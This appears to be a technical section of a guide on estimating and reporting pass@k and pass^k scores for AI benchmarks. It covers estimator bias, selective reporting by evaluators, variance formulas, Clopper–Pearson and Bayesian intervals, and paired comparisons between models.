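Scores that count a task as solved when any of its n trials succeeds are comparable only when n is the same. Suppose system A succeeds with probability 0.1 on every task and gets 20 trials, while system B succeeds with probability 0.2 and gets 5. A solves about 88% of the tasks and B about 67%, although B is twice as likely to succeed on any attempt. If a task counts only when all n trials succeed, which estimates pass^n, more trials lower the score instead. A system with p = 0.9 on every task scores 73% with three trials and 35% with ten.

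*PythonSaga* reports both kinds of score. Its results table gives pass@1 and pass@10, but its chart of results by programming concept counts a problem as solved if any of the 20 samples passed. By that rule, GPT-4 solved 42.3% of the basic problems, 46.6% of the intermediate ones and 32.8% of the advanced ones. Yadav and colleagues state the rule clearly, but these percentages are pass@20 and are not comparable with the table's pass@10 of 33.1%.

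The number of trials per task, n, differs a lot between published scores. The evaluation of StarCoder, a code model, used 200 samples for open models and 20 for models available only through an API. That difference affects only the precision of scores computed with the combinatorial formula, but it would change what the any-success rule measures. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that papers too rarely report the number of runs behind a pass@1 score, which makes the scores hard to check.

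*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises the different mistake of setting n to the number of test cases for one submission instead of the number of independent attempts. Suppose a program passes nine of its ten tests. It has failed the task, so the evaluator has one trial and no successes. But putting n = 10 and c = 9 into the combinatorial formula gives a pass@1 of 0.9 and a pass@2 of 1. The formula is correct, but the ten tests all examine the same attempt, so they don't show whether a second attempt would succeed.

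### Selecting runs, trials or tasks

Even a correct formula gives biased results if the evaluator chooses the data after seeing the outcomes, for example by running the whole benchmark several times and reporting only the best run. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B ten times with one set of agent software. It averaged 23.9%, and its best run scored 26.4%. At temperature 0, the same pairing averaged 22.3% and its best run scored 25.2%.

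If run scores follow a roughly normal distribution, the best of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten about 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, that adds 1.7 or 2.3 points, as much as many claimed improvements. The best full run also doesn't estimate pass@k, which is usually much higher because it takes the best attempt on each task separately.

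Selecting separately for each task, such as by trying several prompts on every task and keeping the best-scoring prompt for each task, causes a larger bias than picking the best full run. Adding tasks makes the score of a full run less variable, which reduces the bias from picking the best run, but it doesn't reduce the bias from selecting within each task.

*Certified Interface Aliases* (2026), a paper on how vision-language models receive their inputs, includes a simulation of this problem. No option was truly better for any item, but picking the best-scoring option for each item still produced an apparent gain of 0.125 with 80 items and 0.128 with 1,200. On real data, the estimated gain fell from 0.101 to 0.056 when the researchers chose the best options using one set of repeated measurements and scored them on another. Evaluators can do the same with prompts or settings, choosing them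 on some trials and reporting results from others.

Rerunning only the failures is another form of selection. An evaluator who reruns each failed trial once, and counts it as a success if the rerun succeeds, is reporting pass@2 as accuracy. A task with p = 0.5 then appears to have p = 0.75. The effect on pass^k can be even larger. A task with p = 0.9 appears to have p = 0.99, which raises its pass^5 from 0.59 to 0.95. Rerunning only the successes has the opposite effect, because a trial then has to succeed twice to count.

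Dropping ordinary failures as "technical problems" inflates both metrics as well, just as removing the crashed trial did in the earlier example.

Removing tasks that look impossible or broken because no trial solved them can have the same effect. If every task has p = 0.1 and gets five trials, about 59% of the tasks will have no successes. Removing them raises the apparent mean accuracy from 10% to 24% and the apparent pass@5 from 41% to 100%. Evaluators can remove a broken task, but the evidence that it is broken should come from the task itself, and they should examine the solved tasks just as carefully.

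### Spotting the shortcuts in a report

| Shortcut | Error in pass@k | Error in pass^k | Sign in a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in estimator | Too low | Too high | The formula contains powers of c/n, or k exceeds n and the report describes no model |
| Pooled estimator | Too high | Too low | The score equals 1 − (1 − m)^k or m^k, where m is the mean accuracy |
| Any-success or all-success score labelled with a k below n | Too high | Too low | The text says "solved in any run" or "in every run", or n differs between systems |
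| Test cases counted as trials | Either direction; pass@1 too high | Too high | n equals the number of tests, and each task had only one attempt |
| Best of several full runs | Too high | Too high | The report mentions several runs but gives one score and no average |
| Failures rerun or dropped | Too high | Too high | Some tasks have more or fewer trials than others, with no rule fixed in advance |

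A reader who has only the published scores can check them against two limits. For a benchmark with mean accuracy m, the true pass@k cannot exceed 1 − (1 − m)^k, and the true pass^k cannot be lower than m^k. For example, a pass@1 of 30% limits pass@5 to 83%, so a reported pass@5 of 90% exceeds the limit. Random variation can push an estimate slightly past a limit, but a gap of seven points on a large benchmark suggests a mislabelled k, selected results, or different settings for the two scores.

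## How uncertain an estimate for one task is

An unbiased estimate for a single task can still be far from the true value. Suppose an agent has a success probability of 0.9, so its true pass^4 is 0.656, and an evaluator runs eight trials. The combinatorial estimate then has only six possible values:

| Successes in 8 trials | Probability | pass^4 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% | 1 |
| 7 | 38% | 0.5 |
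| 6 | 15% | 0.214 |
| 5 | 3.3% | 0.071 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.014 |
| 3 or fewer | 0.04% | 0 |

Over many repetitions these values average 0.656, but no single evaluation can produce 0.656, or anything else between 0.5 and 1.

### The exact variance

The standard error is the square root of the variance. Milletarì and Kundu give an exact formula for the variance of the pass^k estimate:

If a task's n trials are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the variance of the unbiased pass^k estimate, C(c, k) / C(n, k), is Σ C(k, r) · C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k) × (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k)), summing over r from 1 to k. Here c is the number of successful trials, and r is the number of trials that two subsets of size k share.

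The formula is a special case of the theory of U-statistics that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948. It follows from the fact that the estimator averages the 0-or-1 scores of all groups of k trials. The variance of an average equals the average covariance over all pairs of its terms, including each term paired with itself. (Covariance measures how strongly two quantities vary together.) The covariance of two groups' scores depends only on r, the number of trials they have in common:

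- C(k, r) · C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k) is the share of pairs with exactly r trials in common. If we fix one group, the other must take r of its trials from the k inside that group and k − r from the n − k outside it.
- p^(2k − r) is the probability that both groups score 1. Together they contain 2k − r different trials, and all of these must succeed.
- p^(2k) is the product of the two groups' average scores, which is the probability that both would score 1 if they were independent.

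Two groups with no trials in common really are independent, so r = 0 contributes nothing and the sum starts at 1.

For n = 8 and k = 4 there are 70 groups. Any given group shares no trials with 1 of them, one trial with 16, two with 36, three with 16, and all four with 1, which is the group itself. With p = 0.9, the variance is

(16 × 0.048 + 36 × 0.101 + 16 × 0.160 + 1 × 0.226) / 70 = 0.103,

so the standard error is 0.320.

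For five trials with p = 0.5 and k = 2, the formula gives 0.6 × (0.125 − 0.0625) + 0.1 × (0.25 − 0.0625) = 0.05625. We can check this directly from the earlier table by squaring each estimate, weighting each square by the probability of its c, adding the results, and subtracting the square of the true value. This gives (10 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.09 + 5 × 0.36 + 1) / 32 − 0.0625, which is also 0.05625. The direct method is often easier to program.

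A pass@k estimate has the same uncertainty as a pass^k estimate with p replaced by 1 − p. This is because the pass@k estimate is 1 minus the estimated chance that all k trials fail, and subtracting a quantity from 1 does not change its variance. For example, a pass@4 estimate for a task with p = 0.1 has the same standard error as a pass^4 estimate for a task with p = 0.9.

### How the error shrinks with more trials

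When n equals k, there is only one group of k trials, so the estimate must be 0 or 1. Only the r = k term in the formula is then nonzero, so the variance is p^k − p^(2k). For p = 0.9 and k = 4, the standard error is 0.475, close to the 0.5 of a fair coin toss scored as 0 or 1.

| Trials (n) | Standard error of pass^4 at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.475 |
| 8 | 0.320 |
| 16 | 0.222 |
| 32 | 0.156 |
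| 80 | 0.098 |

Pooling eight trials gives a slightly more precise estimate than averaging two separate batches of four. Averaging the batches' 0-or-1 results would give a standard error of 0.336. The combinatorial estimator lowers it to 0.320 because it also uses the 68 groups of four that mix trials from both batches. Even with 80 trials, the standard error is still about 0.1.

### Estimating the standard error from the counts

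The variance formula contains p, which the evaluator doesn't know, so Milletarì and Kundu use the observed rate c/n instead. With six successes in eight trials, c/n is 0.75 and the estimated standard error for pass^4 is 0.287. The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, then runs from −0.35 to 0.78, although a probability cannot be negative.

The recipe fails when every trial has the same result. If c is 0 or n, every term in the formula is zero, so the estimated standard error is zero even if p is not 0 or 1. In the example with p = 0.9, all eight trials succeed 43% of the time, and the evaluator then reports a pass^4 of 1 with a standard error of zero, when the true value is 0.656. With four trials, all of them succeed 66% of the time.

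These zeros pull down the average variance estimate. For p = 0.9 and k = 4, the true variance with four trials is 0.226, but the estimate from c/n averages 0.066. With eight trials, the true variance is 0.103 and the estimate averages 0.055. Evaluators who use this method will therefore tend to overstate how precise their results are.

### Why an unbiased variance estimate needs 2k trials

An unbiased estimate of the variance exists only if n is at least 2k. As in the earlier proof that k cannot exceed n, the average of anything computed from n trials is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. The variance is a polynomial of degree 2k, because its coefficient on p^(2k) is never zero. With fewer than 2k trials, no function of the results can have an average equal to the variance for every p. At k = 1, this is the familiar rule that a single observation is not enough to estimate a variance.

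With 2k trials or more, the unbiased estimate is simple. The variance is the average of the squared estimate minus p^(2k), and p^(2k) is just pass^k with 2k in place of k, so the combinatorial estimator covers it:

variance estimate = (pass^k estimate)² − C(c, 2k) / C(n, 2k).

For pass@k, replace c by n − c and use the estimated chance that all k trials fail in place of the pass^k estimate.

This variance estimate is unbiased but not reliable for one task. With n = 8 and k = 4, the estimate is 0 after eight successes, 0.25 after seven and 0.046 after six. These estimates average out to the true value, 0.103, but the most likely one is 0. The formula is mainly useful for adding up the variances of many tasks, because the errors then tend to cancel.

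### The advice to run 2k to 4k trials

*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends running between 2k and 4k trials per problem, which it concludes is enough for a "sufficiently stable" estimate of pass@k. The paper studies diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens in a flexible order. The lower end of its range is also the minimum for an unbiased variance estimate, but the paper reaches it differently. It finds the value of p that makes the variance largest, assumes that every problem has that p, and calculates the 95% margin of error for a whole benchmark.

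For an average over the 164 problems in HumanEval, the coding benchmark introduced with Codex, the worst-case margin is ±5.0 percentage points with n = 32 and k = 16, and ±3.4 points with n = 128 and k = 32. The margin for one problem is √164, or about 12.8, times as large, which is roughly ±64 points at n = 2k and ±43 points at n = 4k. The figures for other benchmarks imply nearly the same margins for one problem, because the worst case depends mostly on the ratio of n to k.

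So the advice is reasonable for an average over hundreds of tasks, but it calls for far too few trials to support a claim about one task. Narrowing the worst-case margin for a single task's pass^4 to ±10 points would take about 300 trials, or 75 times k.

Small benchmarks fall in between. For the 30 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, Fang and colleagues give a worst-case margin of ±7.9 points with n = 128 and k = 32. On AIME 2025, their method had a pass@k of 34.4%, about five points above the next best. That lead is smaller than the worst-case margin on either score.

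They reply that the real error is smaller than the worst case, since p is rarely at its worst value on every problem and is often exactly 0 on hard ones. That is true, but the worst value is realistic. With n = 32 and k = 16, it is about 3.5%, and evaluators use a large k to find the kind of problem that a model solves about once in 30 attempts.

### When the large-sample formula fails

Many papers use a simpler approximation from the delta method, which replaces a curve with its tangent. The variance of c/n is p(1 − p)/n. Multiplying this by the squared slope of the metric at p gives:

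- pass^k: k² × p^(2k − 1) × (1 − p) / n
- pass@k: k² × (1 − p)^(2k − 1) × p / n

This matches the r = 1 term of the exact formula when k is fixed and n is very large. It therefore leaves out pairs of groups that share two or more trials. Such pairs are rare when n is much larger than k², but not when n is close to k.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, derive the pass@k version and describe it as highly accurate for sufficiently large n. They use pass@k to track models during training, to get steadier scores than single attempts provide. But they generate only 16 trials per problem and report results up to pass@16, so n equals k at the top of their range. The formula can be badly wrong there:

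| p | Exact standard error of pass@16, n = 16 | Delta-method value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.496 | 0.404 |
| 0.2 | 0.165 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 0.0039 | 0.00006 |

Any error in the approximation understates the combinatorial estimator's true variance, because the approximation equals the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest variance that any unbiased estimator could have.

The delta-method approximation is good if its standard error, divided by p^k for pass^k or by (1 − p)^k for pass@k, is well below 1. For pass^4 with p = 0.9 and n = 8, this ratio is 0.47, and the approximate standard error of 0.309 is close to the exact 0.320. In the table's middle row the ratio is 2, and the approximation is too small by a factor of about three. The evaluator has to guess p to calculate the ratio, so it is worth trying several values that fit the counts. Using only c/n isn't enough, because for k of 2 or more the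 delta method also gives a standard error of zero when c is 0 or n.

The formula also counts against the general claim by Wang and colleagues that pass@k replaces a high-variance measurement with a low-variance one. With n = k = 16, the formula gives pass@16 a lower variance than a single trial only if p is above about 9%. At p = 0.05, the exact variance of the pass@16 estimate is 0.246, about five times the single-trial variance of 0.0475. Their experimental results don't depend on the formula, though. In one experiment, pass@16 rose more steadily during training than pass@1 on all four mathematics and coding benchmarks. In another, with three models on the same benchmarks, it rose more steadily in only eight of the twelve comparisons.

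### An interval that works with few trials

For a single task, it is safer to find an interval for p and then convert its ends to the metric. The Clopper–Pearson interval (1934) uses exact binomial probabilities rather than a large-sample approximation. For six successes in eight trials, the 95% interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.97. Six or more successes would have only a 2.5% chance if p were 0.35, as would six or fewer if p were 0.97.

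Raising both ends of the interval for p to the fourth power gives an interval for pass^4 of about 0.015 to 0.88, around an estimate of 0.214. This is valid because p^k rises with p, so p^4 lies inside the converted interval exactly when p lies inside the original one. Whatever p is, the interval contains the true value in at least 95% of repeated evaluations. The percentage is usually higher because c can only be a whole number, and this makes the interval somewhat wider.

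The same interval for p can be converted into one for pass@k, because pass@k also rises with p. The combinatorial estimate of pass@4 is 1 here, because only two trials failed and so any four trials include a success. The converted interval runs from 0.82 to just under 1.

Statistical software can calculate the ends from the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1:

```
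interval(n, c, k):
    low  = 0 if c = 0, else the 0.025 quantile of Beta(c, n - c + 1)
    high = 1 if c = n, else the 0.975 quantile of Beta(c + 1, n - c)
    pass^k interval: low^k to high^k
    pass@k interval: 1 - (1 - low)^k to 1 - (1 - high)^k
```

This method gives sensible intervals even when all trials succeed or all fail. For eight successes in eight trials, the pass^4 interval runs from 0.16 to 1, whereas the estimated standard error was zero. The method also works when n is less than 2k, or even less than k, because it doesn't estimate the variance.

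The combinatorial estimate can fall just outside its own interval. Three successes in four trials give a pass^4 estimate of 0, but the interval runs from 0.001 to 0.975. The estimate is 0 because the only group of four trials includes a failure, but the true pass^4 can be 0 only if p = 0, which the three successes rule out. Both calculations are correct, but a reader who sees only the 0 will be misled. Reporting the counts as well, here 3 out of 4, avoids the problem.

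These intervals are for individual tasks. Averaging their endpoints over a benchmark would give a range much too wide for the benchmark average, because the errors on different tasks partly cancel.

### Bayesian estimates and the prior

A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of p is before any trials, and updates it with the counts. The Python library scorio does this separately for each task and by default uses a uniform prior, which treats all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After c successes in n trials, the updated distribution for p is Beta(c + 1, n − c + 1). The mean of p^k under that distribution is

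(c + 1)/(n + 2) × (c + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (c + k)/(n + k + 1).

For six successes in eight trials, the mean pass^4 is 7/10 × 8/11 × 9/12 × 10/13, or 0.294. For pass@k, the evaluator replaces c, the number of successes, with the number of failures and subtracts the product from 1.

The standard deviation of the updated distribution is never zero, which is a real advantage. After eight successes in eight trials, the mean pass^4 is 0.69 and the standard deviation is 0.22. But scorio converts the standard deviation into an interval with a normal approximation and cuts off whatever falls below 0 or above 1. That suits an average over many tasks better than a single task. For one task, it is better to take the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the distribution for p and convert them, as with the exact interval. The results for six successes in eight trials differ considerably:

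| Method | pass^4 estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial, ± 1.96 estimated standard errors | 0.214 | −0.35 to 0.78 |
| Combinatorial, with converted Clopper–Pearson interval | 0.214 | 0.015 to 0.88 |
| Uniform prior, normal approximation | 0.294 | 0 to 0.67 |
| Uniform prior, converted quantiles | 0.294 | 0.026 to 0.73 |

The Bayesian intervals are narrower partly because the prior adds information, which may be wrong. The prior's effect is clearest for a task with no successes in ten trials. The estimated probability that the next ten attempts all fail is 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21, so the mean pass@10, the probability of at least one success in those attempts, is 10/21, or about 0.48.

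Most of that 0.48 comes from the uniform prior, which implies a mean pass@10 of 10/11, or 0.91, before the first trial. This is because most values of p between 0 and 1 make at least one success in ten attempts very likely. The ten failures bring the mean down to 0.48, but more failures don't lower it further if k grows at the same rate as n. With no successes in n trials, the mean pass@n is n/(2n + 1), so 1,000 failures in a row give a mean pass@1000 of almost exactly 0.5.

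Other priors give very different estimates from the same ten failures. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common default that puts more weight near 0 and 1, gives a mean pass@10 of 0.29. A Beta(0.1, 1) prior, under which p has a 63% chance of being below 1%, gives 0.06. The converted Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0 to 0.975, so we can't tell from the data alone which estimate is closest.

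Adding tasks does not remove the influence of a fixed prior. If an agent failed all ten trials on each of 500 tasks, the method in scorio would give the benchmark a pass@10 of 0.476 with a standard deviation of only 0.013, while the combinatorial estimate would be 0. A uniform prior is no longer believable after 5,000 failures in 5,000 trials, but the method estimates each task separately, without using results from the others. An evaluator who reports a per-task Bayesian estimate should therefore state the prior and show how the result changes under at least one other prior.

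## Error bars for a whole benchmark and comparisons between systems

A benchmark average is much more precise than the estimate for any one task, but how precise depends on which tasks it is meant to cover. A score can be accurate to within half a point for the tasks in the benchmark and still be several points off for the wider set of tasks they represent.

### Two sources of variation

Suppose an evaluator draws N tasks independently from a population and runs n trials on each. The variance of the average score is

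(B + W) / N.

B is the variance of the true metric between tasks, which for pass^4 is the variance of p⁴ across the population. W is the trial noise, the single-task variance from the previous section averaged over tasks. Milletarì and Kundu derive this split for mean accuracy and extend it to pass@k and pass^k.

For the fixed-benchmark target, only W/N counts as error, because a repeat of the evaluation would use the same tasks. For the task-population target, both parts count. More trials per task reduce W but not B, while more tasks reduce both parts.

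The table shows both standard errors of pass^4 for 100 tasks from a population in which half the tasks have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1. The true score is 0.328.

| Trials per task | Fixed-benchmark standard error | Task-population standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.034 | 0.047 |
| 8 | 0.023 | 0.040 |
| 32 | 0.011 | 0.035 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.033 |

The population standard error is s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the N per-task estimates. Each estimate equals the task's true value plus trial noise, so the estimates vary from task to task with variance B + W, which s² estimates. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to know B and W separately, and adding another term for trial noise would count that noise twice.

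The standard error for a fixed benchmark includes only the noise from the trials. The evaluator computes it by adding up the unbiased variance estimates for the individual tasks, taking the square root and dividing by N. Those estimates exist only when n is at least 2k. With fewer trials, s/√N is a cautious substitute because its square overestimates the fixed-benchmark variance on average.

### Repeated trials are not extra tasks

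A common mistake is to treat all the trials as independent observations. In the earlier simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, with 20 tasks and 20 trials per task, pooling the 400 trials gave a standard error of 0.025 for the mean accuracy. The correct standard error is 0.073 for the task population and 0.020 for the fixed benchmark.

The pooled formula understates the standard error more as the number of trials per task grows. With 100 trials on each of 20 tasks from the same population, it gives about 0.011, while the correct population standard error is about 0.065.

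Trials of the same task form a cluster, and their results are correlated because they share the task's difficulty. The intraclass correlation, r, measures this as the share of the variance in single-trial results that comes from differences between tasks. It is 1/3 in the simulated population. With m trials per task, the pooled variance is too small by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)r. For 20 trials that factor is 7.3, so the standard error is too small by a factor of 2.7.

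*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes the intraclass correlation as a measure of how stable an agent's results are, with the benchmarks GAIA and FRAMES as case studies. A value near 1 means that repeated trials of a task nearly always agree, while a value near 0 means that the agent's chance of success is about the same on every task. The value therefore depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent, and adding some impossible tasks would often raise it.

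Tasks can form clusters too, for example when five questions concern the same document. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors in this case. The evaluator subtracts the benchmark average from each task's estimate and adds up the differences within each cluster. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared cluster totals, divided by N. If the tasks in a cluster tend to go well or badly together, it is larger than s/√N. With clusters of five tasks and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, it is about 1.7 times as large.

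Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks by Li and colleagues, has 507 tasks from five domains, such as retail and car insurance. Claude Opus 5 has a mean accuracy of 66.5%, with a standard error of 1.9 points across tasks. Its domain averages range from 50.0% for travel bookings to 80.7% for retail. If the target is business domains in general, the sample is only five domains, and their spread gives a standard error of about 5 points. That figure is also rough, because the benchmark's designers chose the domains deliberately.

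### Resampling tasks

The bootstrap is an alternative to the formula. It imitates a repeat of the evaluation by resampling the data:

1. Calculate the pass@k or pass^k estimate for each task.
2. Draw N tasks at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. Each task keeps its estimate from all n trials.
3. Average the estimates of the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as a 95% interval.

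Li and colleagues use this method, keeping all 20 trials of each sampled task together. Their interval for Claude Opus 5's mean accuracy runs from 62.8% to 70.2%, almost the same as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If tasks form clusters, the evaluator should resample whole clusters.

Resampling trials as well as tasks adds the trial noise a second time and puts copies of the same trial into the sample. Drawing with replacement also brings back the bias of the plug-in estimator, so the bootstrap distribution has the wrong centre. For the earlier task with six successes in eight trials, pass^4 estimates from resampled trials average 0.316 instead of 0.214.

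### Small benchmarks

Intervals of ±1.96 s/√N and the simple bootstrap both need a reasonably large number of tasks, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations are roughly normally distributed. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) summarise Bowyer and colleagues' finding that, on small benchmarks, intervals based on the theorem are often too narrow, extend beyond 0 or 1, or shrink to a single point.

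The interval is least reliable when the benchmark score is near 0 or 1. Suppose a benchmark has 30 mathematics problems with 16 trials each, and the population pass@16 is 0.95. Because k equals the number of trials, each problem's estimate is either 0 or 1. In 21% of evaluations, the system solves all 30 problems at least once, so s is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 1. Overall, the nominal 95% interval contains the true value only 78% of the time.

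The bootstrap has the same weakness, because it can only reuse values in the data. In the Thinkingbox results, Mistral-Large-3 has a pass^20 of 0.00%, with a bootstrap interval from 0.00% to 0.00%. The model passed no task in all 20 trials, but it could still do so on a few other tasks in the population.

When k equals n, every per-task estimate is 0 or 1, so the benchmark score is a simple proportion and the Clopper–Pearson interval applies directly. A score of 0 out of 507 tasks gives an interval from 0 to 0.7%. When k is smaller than n, the evaluator can still get a valid interval by using only the first k trials of each task, though the interval will be wider. Both methods assume that tasks are independent draws from the population.

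Hariri and colleagues also report that Bowyer's group found Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior to be well calibrated on small benchmarks. In the simplest version, a single prior applies to the overall score, so its influence fades as tasks are added, unlike that of a separate prior for each task.

### How far scores move between identical runs

Bjarnason and colleagues measured trial noise directly by running agents repeatedly on the same 500 coding tasks. The standard deviations of single-run scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time, and by more than 3 points about one time in six. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore warn that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points from single runs may be noise.

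Setting the temperature to 0 did not reliably reduce the variation between runs. For Qwen3-32B in the researchers' own agent software, the standard deviation was 0.7 points at the usual temperature and 1.2 points at 0. This is weak evidence of an increase, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter and the two values don't differ significantly.

We can also use these figures to roughly split the variance. With pass/fail trials and a mean accuracy of m, the variance between tasks and the average variance of a single trial on a task add up to m(1 − m). DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4%, so the total is 0.226. Its standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs implies a single-trial variance of 500 × 0.015², or about 0.113, so each source accounts for about half of the total. Averaging ten runs lowers the fixed-benchmark error from 1.5 to about 0.5 points,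 but the population error only falls from 2.1 to 1.6.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many runs per agent are needed to detect a given improvement. They require an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. The number of runs is then about 15.7 × (standard deviation / improvement)², rounded up:

| True improvement | Standard deviation 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
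| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

The formula assumes normally distributed run scores, and 11 of the 12 configurations passed a test of that assumption. The numbers apply only to the fixed-benchmark target. Thirty-six runs can show that one agent is a point better on these 500 tasks, but not that it would be better on another 500.

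### Comparing two systems task by task

When two systems attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should subtract one system's estimate from the other's for each task, then analyse the N differences. The population standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √N. Miller also recommends paired differences, which help because tasks that are hard for one system are usually hard for the other, so subtracting removes most of the variation in difficulty.

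In the Thinkingbox results, reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, raised Qwen3.8-27B's mean accuracy from 51.7% to 60.8%, with standard errors of 1.6 and 1.7 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives the difference a standard error of 2.3 points. If the per-task scores had a correlation of 0.7, pairing the scores by task would reduce this to about 1.3 points.

Pairing does not change the fixed-benchmark error. That error contains only trial noise, and the two systems' trials are independent, so their noise variances add.

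The whole calculation is short:

```
d = (estimate for system A) - (estimate for system B), for each task

difference           = mean(d)
population error     = sd(d) / sqrt(N)
fixed-benchmark error = sqrt(sum of both systems' variance estimates) / N
bootstrap interval   = resample the N values of d, as for a single score
```

Thinkingbox compares two systems that clearly differ on the benchmark's own tasks but not clearly in the wider population of tasks. Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.4 by 66.5% to 65.4%, with standard errors of 1.9 and 1.6 points across tasks. Li and colleagues call the two scores compatible, which is reasonable for the population. But the published scores and errors imply that trial noise contributes only about 0.4 points to the error of the difference, so the 1.1-point lead is about three standard errors on these exact 507 tasks.

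Whether confidence intervals overlap is a poor test of whether two systems differ. For two independent and equally precise scores, 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores reaches 2.8 standard errors of the difference, but a gap of 1.96 is enough for significance at the 5% level. With paired data, the intervals can overlap widely even when one system is better on nearly every task.

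### Tests for tasks that switch

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, applied two paired tests to agents that operate a desktop computer. They ran each task three times per setting on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks.

The first is McNemar's test, which suits metrics with k equal to n. Here b is the number of tasks that succeed in all three trials under the new setting but not the old, and c is the number that do so under the old setting but not the new. Other tasks don't affect the test. The difference in pass^3 is (b − c)/N, and it is significant at the 5% level if (b − c)²/(b + c) exceeds 3.84.

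In one experiment, the researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop between trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 20 more reliable tasks (those it passed in all three trials) than it gained, and its pass^3 fell significantly, from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5 lost ten more than it gained, which was not significant. For that difference not to be significant, at least 28 tasks must have switched, including at least nine that became reliable. Some tasks normally switch even without a real change, because three trials measure each task's reliability imprecisely.

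The second is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the change in the number of successes on each task. It can detect improvements that fall short of full reliability, such as a rise from one success to two. When the researchers rewrote the task instructions to make the success criteria explicit, Kimi 2.5 gained an average of 0.14 successes per task in three trials. That gain was significant, but its net gain of nine fully reliable tasks was not.

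For Claude, the same rewriting had the opposite effect. The number of reliable tasks rose significantly, by a net 22, but the success counts did not change significantly. An evaluator who runs both tests and reports whichever is significant will find too many effects, so it is better to choose in advance the test that matches the metric.

### What fine-tuning changed on Thinkingbox

Milletarì and Kundu compare the two versions of Qwen3.8-27B in more detail. Mean accuracy rose in all five domains, with gains ranging from 3.9 points in retail to 14.5 points in banking support. Across all 507 tasks, the observed success rate rose on 291, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90.

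The reported standard errors for the gains are small, at 0.8 points for retail and 1.2 for banking. For banking, the published scores imply that trial noise alone would produce a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the reported figure applies to the fixed benchmark, and the standard error for the population of tasks must be larger. For retail, treating the two scores as independent would give a population standard error of 5.9 points, more than the gain itself. But the paired counts are much more informative. The success rate rose on 45 retail tasks and fell on 16. If rises and falls were equally likely in the population, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand evaluations.

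The paper also tests every task separately and finds 164 significant changes. If training had changed nothing, about 25 of the 507 tests would still be significant at the 5% level. So most of the 164 changes are probably real, but a significant drop on any one task needs more trials before anyone treats it as a regression.

The fine-tuned model's advantage is no longer clear at larger k, since the approximate 95% intervals for the average difference in pass@5 and pass@20 both include zero. The pass^k estimates were higher after training. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve, without greatly increasing the range of tasks it can solve.

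The metrics produce part of this pattern. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.6 on a task, pass@1 rises by 10 points, but pass@5 only rises from 96.9% to 99.0%, so a real improvement can barely change pass@5. An interval that includes zero also doesn't show that the two models are equal.

The task counts are better evidence of how many new tasks the model learned to solve. The original model failed all 20 trials on 54 tasks, and both models failed every trial on 35 tasks. If the two papers used the same trials, as their matching averages suggest, the fine-tuned model solved 19 tasks that the original never did. The observed gain in pass@20 can then be at most 3.7 points, and any tasks that only the original model solved would reduce it. This supports the conclusion that most of the 9-point gain in mean accuracy came from better consistency.

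### Ranking by success rate instead of pass@k

Hariri and colleagues argue that evaluators should rank models by a Bayesian estimate of the success rate instead of pass@k. Their method averages the estimated success probabilities over tasks and can also handle grades other than pass or fail. The scorio library described earlier implements it.

One study compared ranking methods on four sets of competition problems, with 80 trials per problem. It used the ranking by mean accuracy over all 80 trials as the reference, then resampled smaller numbers of trials and measured how well each method reproduced that ranking. Agreement was measured with Kendall's τ, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The Bayesian ranking passed 0.9 with ten trials on all four sets. Pass@2, pass@4, pass@8 and pass^k agreed less with the reference and approached it more slowly as trials were added.

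In a stricter test, the researchers counted how many trials each method needed before its ranking of 11 models matched the reference ranking and no longer changed. On the HMMT 2025 problems, the Bayesian method needed 44 trials on average, and the best pass@k version needed about 70. On BrUMO 2025, the figures were 27 and 49. On AIME 2025, even the Bayesian ranking sometimes did not settle within 80 trials.

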